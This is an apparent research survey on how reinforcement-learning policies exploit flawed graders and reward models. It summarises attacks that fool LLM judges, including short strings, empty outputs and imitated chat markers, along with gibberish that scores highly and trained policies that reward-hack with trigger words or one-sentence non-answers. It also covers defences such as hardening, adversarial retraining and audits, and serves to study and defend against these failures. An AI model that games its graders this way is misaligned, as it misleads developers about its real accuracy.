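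A policy in training has no information about which of its outputs are wrong, so it can't carry out this attack. *On the Robustness of Adversarial Training Against Uncertainty Attacks* (Ledda, Scodeller et al., 2024) describes an attack closer to the policy's situation, in which the attacker has no labels and lowers the classifier's uncertainty on every input. A policy rewarded for the grader's confidence has a similar incentive.

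The standard defence is adversarial training, which adds attacked inputs to the training data with their correct labels. Ledda and colleagues argue that it also protects confidence estimates, because networks trained this way are less confident overall and an attacker can change their uncertainty less. But Galil and El-Yaniv found that it gave no significant protection against their attack.

*Robustness Meets Uncertainty* (Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt, 2026) compared six forms of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, using attacks that change the label. Methods with higher accuracy under attack were not reliably better at abstaining on the errors they still made. To keep the error rate among accepted images at 5%, three of the strongest methods could accept only 18% to 26% of attacked images.

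These findings can be consistent. Suppose an attacker can push a wrong prediction's confidence to 0.99 in an ordinary network, but only to 0.70 in an adversarially trained one. The second network is harder to manipulate, but if its correct predictions have a confidence of about 0.65, any threshold that accepts them also accepts the error.

Sournac and colleagues propose a partial remedy. Their network outputs an amount of evidence for each class, and training penalizes changes in that evidence under attack. This improved accuracy and abstention compared with the other methods. Even so, the average share of images that were misclassified and accepted was about four to five times higher under attack than on clean images, partly because attacks cause more errors.

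### Searching a judge's own distribution

Text can't change by a thousandth of a unit, so attacks on language graders search over words instead. A judge that answers "Yes" or "No" is a convenient target, because its verdict depends on one number, the gap between two logits:

F = z_No − z_Yes

The judge accepts a response when F is negative, so Li, Wu and Liu (2025), in *AdvJudge-Zero*, looked for short strings that make F negative when they replace the whole response. For each of 50 questions, they asked the judge model how a solution might begin and followed its most probable continuations, up to seven tokens long. They put each candidate in the response slot and kept those the judge accepted. The search needs the judge's token probabilities but no gradients or initial list of tricks.

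The strings are fairly probable under the model that produced them. Their perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, is between 1 and 100, while gradient-based attacks produce strings with perplexities in the millions. Li and colleagues infer that a policy could plausibly write such strings in training. That is more likely when the policy resembles the judge.

The experiment covered six general-purpose judges and four sets of problems. In 22 of the 24 combinations, for more than 90% of the problems where the judge had correctly rejected a wrong answer, at least one string in the pool fooled it. This figure depends heavily on the size of the pool, which had 936 strings in one case. If each of those strings independently fooled a judge on only 1% of problems, at least one would succeed on nearly every problem. The median string's success rate was much higher, at 30%.

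The strings succeeded less often when Li and colleagues appended them to a wrong solution instead of replacing the solution with them. The average success rate was 58% on Omni-Judge, a specialized mathematics judge, 27.5% on a small Llama judge, and at most 23% on the Qwen and Gemma judges.

These rates count every acceptance, however narrow. An F of −0.1 is enough, whereas a 95% confidence threshold requires an F below −2.94. A judge that abstained when it was less than 95% confident would therefore accept no more of these strings than the paper reports, and possibly far fewer. But some judges give nearly all their verdicts a probability above 99.9%, so the threshold would make little difference for them.

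Filtering out suspicious text protects only some judges. Removing every string with special symbols, role markers, verdict words or references to the answer reduced the attack's success rate on Omni-Judge from 30.4% to 1.4%. On Qwen3-30B the rate fell only from 98.3% to 94.5%, because ordinary text also worked on that judge. One common English word followed by a comma got 50% to 87% of wrong answers accepted, depending on the problem set.

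### Training against the judge, before and after hardening

Li and colleagues then used GRPO to train a 0.5-billion-parameter policy with Qwen3-30B as the judge, without showing the policy any of the strings. They repeated this with a copy of the judge that they had fine-tuned to reject the strings. Each run produced 8,000 outputs, and they counted a run as collapsed if the judge accepted at least 200 wrong ones.

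| | Original judge | Hardened judge |
|---|---|---|
| Collapsed runs, MATH | 5 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Collapsed runs, GSM8K | 3 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Wrong outputs accepted per run, MATH | 655 | 42 |
| Correct among accepted outputs, MATH | 52.5% | 87.9% |
| Policy accuracy, MATH | 15.4% | 19.0% |

The policies mostly found an exploit that the search had missed. Of the wrong outputs the original judge accepted, 88% were empty. The search had tried strings of one to seven tokens, so it never tested an empty response. Some policies also imitated the markers that separate speakers in a chat, an exploit the search had found.

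Hardening also reduced the number of empty outputs that the judge accepted, from 11,594 to 74 across both problem sets, although the search had never included such outputs. Fine-tuning on known errors can therefore also correct related ones. However, about 12% of the outputs that the hardened judge accepted on MATH were still wrong, and zero collapses in ten runs is compatible with a true collapse rate of up to about 26%. The correctness check was also crude, and Li and colleagues treat the accuracy figures as showing only the direction of the effect.

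A larger policy with 7 billion parameters exploited the original judge less. In three runs, the judge accepted between 96 and 191 wrong outputs, and 85% of the outputs it accepted were correct. A policy that can solve more of the problems has more correct outputs for the judge to reward.

Hardening was less reliable on Omni-Judge. Li and colleagues fine-tuned it on strings found with Llama models and tested it on strings found with other model families. Sampling the training strings at random left the success rate roughly unchanged, at 32%. When they sorted the strings into nine kinds and gave each kind equal weight, the rate fell to 10.0%, and on 3,954 newly found strings it was 12.3%.

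The choice of strings mattered more than their number. Fine-tuning Omni-Judge on ten strings that covered all nine kinds reduced the success rate to 4.0%, while using the ten most effective strings left it at 98%. Using 50 strings, most of them from two kinds, left it at 99.9%. Each result comes from a single fine-tuning run, so the exact figures may not be reliable. But the results suggest that training a grader against its most common errors can leave it open to others.

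### Increasing pressure on process reward models

In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested process reward models in three ways, each with more optimization than the last. One model, from Qwen, is designed to detect the first wrong step, so a solution's reward is its lowest step score. The others, from Skywork, estimate the chance of success, so the reward is the score of the last step.

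The first test only edits existing solutions, so it needs only the grader's scores. Rewording a solution barely changed the rewards, as it should. Inserting a false assumption reduced the Qwen model's reward by 0.78 on average, but the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model's by only 0.15. Deleting the question reduced the rewards by 0.07 and 0.20, respectively. A grader that scores a solution almost as highly without the question must be relying heavily on how the solution reads.

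The second test uses gradients to find up to 100 tokens that, when added to flawed solutions, raise their reward. On eight solutions to AIME problems, it raised the average reward given by the smaller, 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model from 0.24 to 0.95. The same tokens raised the rewards of eight solutions from another year's competition from 0.31 to 0.92. The larger Skywork model's reward rose only from 0.29 to 0.35. The search failed on the Qwen model, where the added tokens lowered the reward.

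In the third test, Tiwari and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy with GRPO on AIME problems, using only a process reward model's score as the reward. With the smaller Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 3% to 4%. With the Qwen model, which had resisted the gradient search, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy had learned to write one sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, and then stop.

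The policy could leave out the flawed solution, but the gradient search had to keep it. Because the reward was the lowest step score, one bad step in that solution could keep the reward low whatever tokens the search added.

The Qwen model's high score for that sentence was arguably not a mistake by the model's own standard, because it had learned to detect wrong steps and the sentence contains none. As in the second case that Arbital describes, the model could be justifiably certain about the wrong target, so a better uncertainty estimate might not have helped. Requiring a final answer would have blocked this exploit.

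Tiwari and colleagues also measured how much of the gain with the Skywork model came from style. On new problems, the trained policy's outputs scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.25 for the original policy's. Rewording the trained policy's outputs without changing their mathematics lowered the average to 0.47, so about 43% of the gain depended on wording. The rest of the gain remained after rewording, but it doesn't show that the reasoning improved, because accuracy was near zero.

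These runs were a severe test of the graders because a small policy can solve almost no AIME problems, as with the hard prompts in the earlier example. The same graders might have done better with a policy that solved half the problems.

### High scores for meaningless text

The outputs in those runs were readable. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) asked whether a reward model could prefer text that any reader would dismiss at once. Their method, TOMPA, trains a language model on a reward model's scores, but scrambles the language model's text before it is scored. In one version, a fixed random table replaces each token with another, so the language model writes ordinary sentences at first but the reward model receives nonsense. GRPO then adjusts the language model to raise the nonsense's score. The method needs no information from the reward model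 except its scores. Zhang and colleagues ran it without a KL penalty.

They tested it on a Skywork reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public benchmark for reward models.

| Text | Average score | Share scoring above GPT-5's answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% |
| Scrambled text before training | −18.2 | 1.1% |
| Scrambled text after training | 43.8 | 100% |

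The reward model gives low scores to most random nonsense but high scores to particular patterns that are very rare among random strings. The search found these patterns within one training run. A developer who tested the model only on random strings would wrongly conclude that it handles unfamiliar text well.

Nothing guides these outputs towards natural language, so they are the least realistic errors in this section. They are useful for testing detectors of unfamiliar text, since a detector that fails to flag them is unlikely to catch subtler ones.

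### Searching for disagreement between graders

TOMPA's outputs are obviously wrong, but most searches produce outputs whose quality is unclear. A searcher who finds a high-scoring answer to an open-ended question needs some way to tell whether it deserves the score. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, use a second reward model for this. Their method, Adv-RM, trains a policy to write outputs that a target model R₁ scores highly and another model R₂ scores very low. If R₁ gives an output more than the starting policy's average score on that prompt, the policy's reward is

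R₁ − λR₂

with λ greater than 1. Otherwise, the policy receives a large deduction. The method needs scores from both models but no gradients or human labels.

The earlier breakdown of a grader's score into true value (v), shared error (b) and individual error (e₁ or e₂) shows which errors this can find. The reward becomes

(1 − λ)(v + b) + e₁ − λe₂

With λ at 10, in the range Bukharin and colleagues used, v and b are both multiplied by −9. The search therefore selects for outputs with low true value, as intended, but it also selects against outputs that both graders overrate.

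| Wrong output | R₁ | R₂ | Reward with λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only R₁ overrates it | 1 | −2 | 21 |
| Both overrate it | 3 | 3 | −27 |

The second output is more dangerous in training because an ensemble of these two graders would also reward it, but Adv-RM penalizes the policy for finding it. Lowering λ to 1 would remove this penalty because b would cancel out, but v would cancel out too, so the search would no longer prefer bad outputs. In an ablation that removed the unequal weights, the success rate fell from 93% to 16%. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that the method may miss outputs that every reward model overrates.

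The search works very well for errors that graders don't share. The table shows how often human reviewers agreed that an output the target model scored higher was worse. It compares the search with a policy trained on the target model's score for three times the number of steps that gave the best results.

| Target reward model | Adv-RM | Ordinary overtraining |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100% | 20% |
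| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79% | 18% |

One of the three models overrated answers that repeated the prompt, another overlooked gibberish in the middle of a long text, and the third overrated text without punctuation. The models seldom overrated the same outputs, as expected from a search that rewards disagreement between them.

Language models were less dependable reviewers than people. Human reviewers confirmed 83% of the successes for the 70-billion-parameter model, while Llama 405B confirmed only 24%. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that such outputs may fool LLM judges too. If so, developers who used an LLM judge to check the outputs would discard many real errors.

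On ordinary outputs from the starting policy, the gap between the two models had almost no correlation with the true score (−0.05). On Adv-RM's outputs, the correlation was −0.70. Part of this stronger correlation probably comes from the search itself, because it selects outputs that R₂ scores low and R₂ is also a measure of quality. Still, the result suggests that the gap is more useful for finding extreme errors than for adjusting the rewards of ordinary outputs.

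### Retraining on the errors

Once a search has found errors, developers can add them to the grader's training data. Bukharin and colleagues paired each adversarial output with an above-average output from the starting policy, labelled the adversarial one as worse, and added about 1,000 such pairs to the original preferences. They then trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded.

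Policies trained with the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as policies trained with an ordinary one. Their peak quality during training was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was a later and smaller decline. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse, perhaps because the adversarial outputs were too similar to one another. The procedure took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

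Nobody checked the added labels. If R₁ gives an unusual answer a high score and R₂ gives it a low one, the method treats R₂'s score as correct. In the human reviews, that assumption failed for up to about a fifth of the outputs, depending on the target. A reward model retrained on such pairs could learn to reject good but unfamiliar answers, a particular concern when a weak grader supervises a stronger policy. Retraining also can't correct an error that both reward models share, such as the bias toward lists in Eisenstein's reward models, because the search would supply no examples of it.

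### Searches with an independent check

A search can find shared errors if it has another way to tell right from wrong. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, start from textbook solutions whose steps are known to be correct. A generator rewrites a step, and a program compares the result with the original to decide whether it is still correct. The generator receives a reward of 1 if the step is wrong and the process reward model accepts it, 0 if the step is wrong and the model rejects it, and −1 if the step is still correct. The process reward model receives 1 for judging a step correctly and −1 for judging it incorrectly. Each model trains for five updates at a time while the other stays fixed.

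The generator produces ordinary-looking mistakes, which detectors of unfamiliar text tend to miss. As the process reward model learns to catch simple errors, the generator has to find subtler ones. Half of the reward model's training data consists of correct steps, and the rest comes from current and past versions of the generator, so that the reward model keeps catching earlier errors.

Juneja and colleagues used the resulting model to guide other language models through mathematics problems. Average accuracy was 3.4 percentage points higher than with the strongest competing process reward model, and 5.3 points higher on unfamiliar kinds of problems. The grader only guided the choice among a few candidate steps, which puts much less optimization pressure on it than training a policy would.

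The method's weak point is the program that decides whether a rewritten step is correct by comparing its wording, names, numbers and order of operations with the reference solution. The program could mark a valid step wrong because it uses a different approach, and the process reward model would then learn to reject it. The method also needs reference solutions, which are scarce for the problems that most need a learned grader.

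Graders that are ordinary programs also make mistakes, and developers can look for these by fuzzing, which means running a program on many automatically generated inputs. To know which verdicts are wrong, a developer can generate inputs that can't be right, such as a correct answer with one digit changed or a working program with a bug added, and see whether the grader still accepts them. Another way is to run two independently written graders on the same inputs and examine the disagreements. Like Adv-RM, this method misses errors that the graders share.

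For rough estimates of accuracy, Li and colleagues used a test that accepts any output containing the reference answer. If the answer is 7, a simple grader based on this test also accepts 17. Changing digits at random would soon reveal that error, but it would probably never produce a list of every whole number from 0 to 999. The grader would accept that list on every AIME problem, because all AIME answers are in that range. This kind of grader gives no confidence score, so a confidence threshold can't screen out its errors.

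### What a search can show

An error found by a search proves that the grader has a weakness, provided that the gold label is right. It doesn't show how often a policy would exploit that weakness. A search that finds no errors shows even less. If a fuzzer generates 10,000 wrong answers by changing digits and the grader rejects them all, the grader's error rate on that kind of answer is probably below 0.03%, but its error rate on other kinds of wrong answers is still unknown.

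Li and Tiwari's groups both searched for errors and then trained policies against the same graders, so it is possible to compare the results.

| Grader | Deliberate search | Policy training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B judge | At least one string worked on every MATH problem tested | 5 of 10 runs collapsed, mostly to empty outputs |
| Omni-Judge | At least one string worked on 99% of MATH problems | No collapse |
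| General-verifier | No string worked on MATH | 5 of 5 runs collapsed |
| Skywork process reward model, 1.5 billion parameters | Reward rose from 0.24 to 0.95 | Reward above 0.8, accuracy at most 3% to 4% |
| Qwen process reward model | Reward fell | Reward of 1.0, accuracy of 0% |

The search results were poor predictors of what happened in training, though five graders are only weak evidence. Omni-Judge was almost completely vulnerable to the strings, but the small policy never discovered them. General-verifier, another specialized judge, had looked safest in the search, but in training it made up the missing final answers to unfinished solutions and then approved them. The search couldn't have revealed this because none of its strings was an unfinished solution.

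Li and colleagues also fooled general-verifier on 32% of MATH problems with a separate attack that imitated chat formatting. After hardening Omni-Judge, they attacked it again with 50 candidate strings drawn from its own distribution, and none worked. This is weak evidence that the hardening worked, because the same kind of search had found no widely effective strings before the hardening either. The strings that had fooled Omni-Judge came from other models.

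An attacker can test any text, but a policy can find an error only by writing an output that triggers it. The KL penalty also discourages very unlikely text. Suppose an ordinary policy would give each token of TOMPA's gibberish a probability of one in 100,000. For a text of 2,048 tokens, the earlier formula β × log(1/q) gives a required reward advantage of about 236 points at a β of 0.01, but the gibberish scored 26 points more than GPT-5's answers. At a β of 0.001 the required advantage is about 24 points, so the penalty would no longer outweigh the gain in reward, but the policy would still be extremely unlikely to write such a text even once.

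A policy might not reach TOMPA's high-scoring texts gradually. In another version of TOMPA, Zhang and colleagues cut the finished texts short and scored the beginnings. Texts of up to 1,792 tokens scored below GPT-5's answers on average, and the score jumped only near the full length. An empty output, by contrast, requires only one token, the one that ends the response.

A policy also has advantages over an attacker. It can change an entire output, while many searches only append a string or alter one step. It tries thousands of outputs on the real training prompts without having to identify which ones are wrong.

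For these reasons, Tiwari and colleagues recommend testing a grader with a trial run of reinforcement learning before using it. Developers would need gold labels for a sample of the outputs the grader accepts, especially those it accepts most confidently. A trial run may still miss errors that a more capable policy or a longer run would find.

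## When training reinforces a grader's error

In training runs by Li's group, a policy learned to exploit some of a grader's errors and never found others. Whether a policy learns to exploit an error depends largely on whether the error follows a pattern.

*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of grader error. With random error, the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the output is correct. With systematic error, it also depends on the prompt or on what the output contains, as when a grader accepts every answer that includes a certain word. A policy can learn to trigger systematic errors, and the share of wrong outputs that the grader accepts then rises during training. With random errors that share stays constant, because the policy can't learn to trigger them.

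### Random error and the factor J

As before, T is the share of correct outputs that the grader accepts and F is the share of wrong ones. If acceptance earns 1 and error is random, a correct output earns T on average and a wrong one earns F. A policy with accuracy c has an average reward of

T × c + F × (1 − c) = F + (T − F) × c

The difference T − F is Youden's index, J. A perfect grader has a J of 1, and a grader that ignores the output has a J of 0. As long as J is positive, the policy can raise its average reward only by raising its accuracy.

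Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, work out how GRPO responds to such a reward. Let w be the share of wrong outputs to a prompt. The average reward is T − Jw, so a correct output scores Jw above average and a wrong one scores J(1 − w) below it. The gap between them is J, and GRPO divides it by the standard deviation of the rewards, s. In the simplest version of the model, w changes at a rate of

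−η × (J / s) × w² × (1 − w)²

where η is the learning rate. One factor of w(1 − w) is there because the policy needs both correct and wrong outputs to compare. The other comes from the way probabilities respond to changes in the network's outputs, which is slow near 0 and 1.

Everything in this expression except J is positive, so the sign of J determines the direction of learning. Wrong outputs die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. If J is zero, the policy drifts without improving. Rad's group summarizes this as "rate, not fate", because a smaller positive J slows learning but doesn't change where it ends. A KL penalty stops the policy before it reaches either extreme but doesn't reverse the direction.

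The slowdown can be severe on hard prompts. Suppose T is 0.75 and F is 0.25, so J is 0.5. When the policy is right half the time, the formula gives half the training speed of a perfect grader. When the policy is right 1% of the time, training is about nine times slower than with a perfect grader, because randomly accepted wrong outputs far outnumber the correct ones.

To test the predictions, Rad and his coauthors trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,239 Python problems for 1,410 steps, without a KL penalty. They randomly flipped the verdicts of a test-based checker.

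| J | Wrong outputs accepted | Correct outputs rejected | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | 12.8% |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The direction matches the prediction in every row. The noisy runs stopped well short of the clean one, so it is unknown whether they would eventually have caught up. Accuracy fell much faster at a J of −0.1 than it rose at 0.3. Rad and colleagues suggest that some of this came from outputs that exceeded the length limit and automatically scored zero, which would have lowered J further.

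At a J of 0.3, false positives did more harm than false negatives. The paper connects this to its results for late training, but those results imply the opposite, that errors should disappear faster when the grader never rejects a correct output. The formula does match the observed difference early in training. At the starting accuracy of 12.8%, it predicts that learning is more than twice as fast with only false negatives as with only false positives.

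### Correcting the gradient for noise

If developers know the error rates, they can remove the effect of random error from the average update. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways to do this. The first replaces each reward r with

(r − F) / J

If the grader accepts 10% of wrong outputs (F = 0.1) and 80% of correct ones (T = 0.8), the corrected reward is 1.29 for an accepted output and −0.14 for a rejected one. Correct outputs then average exactly 1 and wrong ones 0. GRPO would normally cancel this correction, because it subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. Cai et al. therefore use the corrected rewards without that normalization.

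The second correction needs only the false negative rate, 1 − T. It weights accepted outputs by that rate, here 0.2, and rejected ones by −T, here −0.8. Correct outputs then have an average weight of zero and wrong ones −0.7, so the expected update points in the same direction as with perfect rewards. To estimate the rate during training, the researchers sent a random sample of rejected answers to a small LLM judge. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with the correction averaged 43.1% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 41.1% when trained with the same rule-based grader without it.

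Both corrections assume that the error rates don't depend on the output. Suppose the grader in the example always accepts answers containing a certain phrase. The first correction gives every accepted answer 1.29, so a wrong answer with the phrase always gets more than the average of 1 for a correct answer.

Cai and colleagues tested errors that varied with the output. Their grader rejected 5% of correct answers in some formats and 45% in others, and the exact text of each output determined whether its verdict flipped. Training without a correction lowered average accuracy from 20.3% to 17.6%, even though J was at least 0.35 for every format. Training with the two corrections raised it to 31.2% and 31.9%. These errors were systematic by the strict definition, but the flips followed no pattern that a policy could learn, since changing one word could reverse them. The test therefore provides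 little evidence about errors that a policy can learn to cause.

### Planted errors in an arithmetic grader

Egashira's group planted learnable errors in an otherwise perfect grader. The task was to add and subtract three to six decimal numbers, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps with DAPO, a variant of GRPO, using four outputs per problem. Because a program could check every sum, they could measure true accuracy and the grader's error rates throughout training. The table shows accuracy on new problems after training.

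| Grader used in training | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy, sampled as in training) | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Perfect | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts a random 50% of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects a random 50% of correct answers | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common formula marker | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the true value | 69.2% | 54.3% |
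| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The paper sorts the results into delay, plateau and collapse. Random error mostly delayed learning, though when the grader rejected half of OLMo's correct answers, the model was still 13 points behind after 500 steps. Systematic false negatives also caused only delay, because the policy learned to avoid whatever the grader wrongly rejected. In an extreme case, the grader rejected every correct answer written in English. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that confused the language detector. Both then improved at arithmetic.

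Systematic false positives did lasting damage. The grader that tolerated near misses was accepting almost every wrong answer by about step 50. From then on, nearly all outputs in a group got the same reward, so their advantages were zero and learning stalled, with accuracy staying roughly where it was. If a grader accepts everything, the error rate among accepted outputs equals the policy's error rate, about 46% for OLMo in this case.

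The "python" result shows that J can be badly misleading when errors are systematic. That grader accepted every correct answer, so T was 1 and J was 1 − F, which can't be negative. Few of the starting policy's wrong answers contained the word, so J also started high. By Rad's rule, the policy should have improved throughout, but its accuracy fell almost to zero.

The same patterns appeared across three random seeds, with two other training algorithms and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

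### Which triggers do damage

Rewarding a trigger word also reinforced everything that tended to come with it, so both policies did more than add the word to their usual answers. The policy rewarded for "Certainly" opened with the word and then worked through the arithmetic, mostly correctly. The policy rewarded for "python" wrote a short program and then made up the program's output. For the sum above, it gave about −33.05 instead of the correct 79.637.

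Egashira and colleagues measure this association with a quantity they call conditional advantage. They compute each output's advantage using the true verdicts, then average it over the outputs that contain the trigger:

C = (sum of true advantages of outputs containing the trigger) / (number of such outputs)

In a group of four outputs with two correct, each correct output has a true advantage of +1 and each wrong output has −1. C is +1 for a phrase that appears only in the two correct outputs, and 0 for a phrase that appears in one correct output and one wrong output.

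To see how C relates to the outcome, they listed three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the starting policy's outputs. They trained OLMo once for each of 30 phrases with positive C and once for each phrase in a random quarter of the 119 with negative C. In each run, they made the grader accept any output that contained that run's phrase. These four runs are typical.

| Phrase | Share of outputs at the start | C | Final accuracy | What the policy learned |
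|---|---|---|---|---|
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% | To repeat the prompt without answering |
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% | To use the phrase while adding correctly |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% | To use the phrase while adding correctly |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% | To solve the problem without the phrase |

Common phrases with a negative C tended to cause collapse, while phrases with a positive C tended to cause a plateau even if they started out rare. Rare phrases with a negative C usually disappeared and did no harm. This is probably because training can reward either the trigger or correct arithmetic, and one can displace the other. If phrases appeared independently across outputs, "reason step by" would be in about 42% of the groups of four at the start, and "let me verify" in 22%. In groups without the trigger, training rewards correct answers,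 which are less likely than wrong ones to contain a phrase with negative C.

Both quantities depend on the starting policy as well as the grader. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python", so that trigger had no effect on it. But tolerating near misses, which had caused a plateau in the other models, made this one collapse at every tolerance tested except the smallest. Developers can't call a grader's error harmless without specifying which policy they will train.

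The trigger's reliability also matters. When "python" got a wrong answer accepted only 80% of the time, accuracy no longer collapsed permanently. Qwen's accuracy fell at first, then began to recover after about 100 steps. At 50%, neither policy exploited the trigger and training was nearly normal. The difference in average reward may explain this. A correct answer always earned 1, while a wrong one with the trigger earned an average of 0.8 or 0.5, so a policy that could do the arithmetic would earn more by returning to it. When the trigger always works, the two rewards are equal.

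### A narrower tolerance that did more damage

A grader that accepts fewer wrong outputs can make training worse. Egashira's group took the grader that accepted near misses and halved its tolerance, so that it allowed errors in only one direction, either too high or too low. Every wrong answer the new graders accepted would also have passed the old one, but accuracy ended up lower than with the symmetric tolerance, especially for OLMo.

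The researchers attribute this to a one-sided signal that pushes the policy to overestimate or underestimate. To see how that could happen, suppose the true sum is 100 and the policy makes small arithmetic errors. If the grader accepts anything from 90 to 110, the policy does best by aiming at 100. If the grader accepts only 100 to 110, the policy is safer deliberately aiming too high, at 105, because an answer even slightly below 100 gets no reward.

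### Mixing in a perfect checker

Developers who can't check every output properly might still be able to check the outputs from some training steps. Egashira's group tested this by alternating the flawed grader with the perfect one. When they used the perfect grader in one step out of ten, most runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. With the "python" trigger, one step in ten only slowed the collapse, but one step in two prevented it.

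In most cases the policy kept using the trigger but also learned to do the arithmetic correctly. The flawed grader then accepted every answer, so the policy learned only from the perfect grader's steps. But the flawed grader was not fixed, and if developers later used it to filter the policy's answers, it would accept every wrong one.

### When reward rises while correctness falls

The planted-error experiments show what happened with particular triggers. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, derive more general conditions for a grader that stays fixed and accepts every correct output. Write p for the share of all outputs that the grader accepts and q for the share of accepted outputs that are wrong. The share of all outputs that are correct is then

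p × (1 − q)

They model training as gradient flow, in which the policy moves continuously in the direction that raises p fastest. Acceptance can never fall under this process, but correctness falls whenever

p × (rate of increase of q) > (1 − q) × (rate of increase of p)

The left side is the correctness lost as errors take a larger share of the accepted outputs, and the right side is the correctness gained as the grader accepts more. Suppose p rises from 50% to 60%. If q also rises from 20% to 30%, correct outputs go from 40% to 42% of the total. If q rises to 40% instead, they fall to 36%, even though the reward is the same in both cases.

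Two effects determine whether q grows. The first, which the paper calls leakage, is overlap between the features that make an output correct and those that make the grader accept an error. For example, if correct solutions are longer than rejected ones, and accepted errors are longer still, an update that favours length reinforces the accepted errors most. The second is that accepted errors contribute to each update in proportion to their current share, so a larger q tends to increase q further.

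In the paper's simplest example, the policy has one adjustable number each for correct outputs, accepted errors and rejected outputs, and q grows exactly when accepted errors are already more common than correct outputs. This is consistent with the earlier result that a gated reward preserves the mix of accepted outputs to each prompt, because that result is about the best possible policy under a KL penalty. Gradient flow describes the path training takes, here without a penalty, and along that path the more common kind of accepted output can increase its share.

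Rad's group similarly found that when several ways of solving a problem earn the same reward in GRPO, the one that is most common at the start eventually displaces the others. They proved this for correct solutions, but it presumably also applies to a wrong solution that the grader always accepts, which would help explain why common triggers are more dangerous.

Moya's group tested the theory in a small simulated task. When 10% of accepted outputs were wrong at the start, correctness and reward rose together. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning.

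### What the training record can't reveal

Moya and colleagues prove that, in general, a developer can't notice the problem by studying the training run, even with a record of every prompt, output, verdict and gradient.

A grader might accept two kinds of proof, A and B, when only one is valid. Its verdicts are the same whichever one is valid, so the policy receives the same updates and the training record is identical. Any method that uses only that record must give the same answer in both cases, and it will be wrong in one of them. For the same reason, no adjustment based on the record alone is guaranteed to reduce errors without reducing correct outputs. The proof of this result covers KL penalties explicitly. It should also cover penalties based on the grader's confidence, because its confidence in each kind of proof would be the same in both cases.

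The result concerns guarantees, so a method without one can still work on a particular task. The obstacle also disappears if we know something about correctness that rules out one of the two worlds, such as that two different answers to the same sum can't both be right. The gold labels used to calibrate a grader also give us this kind of knowledge, but they describe outputs from before training.

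### A correction built from audits

Audits, in which a trusted checker examines some of the accepted outputs, can provide the missing information. The obvious way to use them is to lower the probability of the wrong outputs the checker finds. Because the model uses the same weights to produce all its outputs, this can also lower the probability of correct ones, as it did at first in the simulated task.

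The paper's remedy is to find the direction of weight change that would make the audited errors more common, then remove the part of it that would also change the acceptance rate. The weights are moved the opposite way along what remains, in addition to the ordinary update. This correction doesn't immediately change how fast the acceptance rate grows. Because accepted outputs are either correct or errors, any probability it takes from the errors must go to the correct outputs.

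The correction reduces errors only if it is stronger than the pressure towards them from the reward. If it stays strong enough throughout training, the error rate among accepted outputs at time t is at most

e^(−λκt) × q(0) + D / (4λκ) × (1 − e^(−λκt))

where λ is the weight on the correction, κ measures how effective it is, and D is the largest pressure towards errors. The initial error rate q(0) fades away, but constant pressure leaves a remainder. If D is 0.4 times λκ, that remainder is at most 10%.

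Moya's group also tested the correction on Qwen2-0.5B. The model had to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules, but the grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint that was wrong except for those two digits, so copying it always earned the reward. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a mixture of 30% correct outputs, 30% incorrect outputs that the grader accepted, and 40% outputs that it rejected.

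| Training | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| GRPO, auditing every accepted output | – | 97.2% |
| GRPO, auditing a quarter of accepted outputs | – | 95.2% |

With ordinary GRPO, about 98% of accepted outputs were wrong. Auditing a quarter of the accepted outputs prevented nearly all of these errors, even though the theorem assumes that audits cover every accepted error. Partial audits can be enough if correcting the errors they catch would also correct the ones they miss.

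The test favoured audits because its errors were of one obvious kind that was common from the start. If a grader confidently accepts several unrelated kinds of error, correcting one might leave the others in place. Random audits would also miss rare errors at first. If an error makes up one in 10,000 accepted outputs, a random sample of 1,000 has only about a 10% chance of including it. Once training has raised that error to 1% of accepted outputs, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance, so audits need to continue throughout training.

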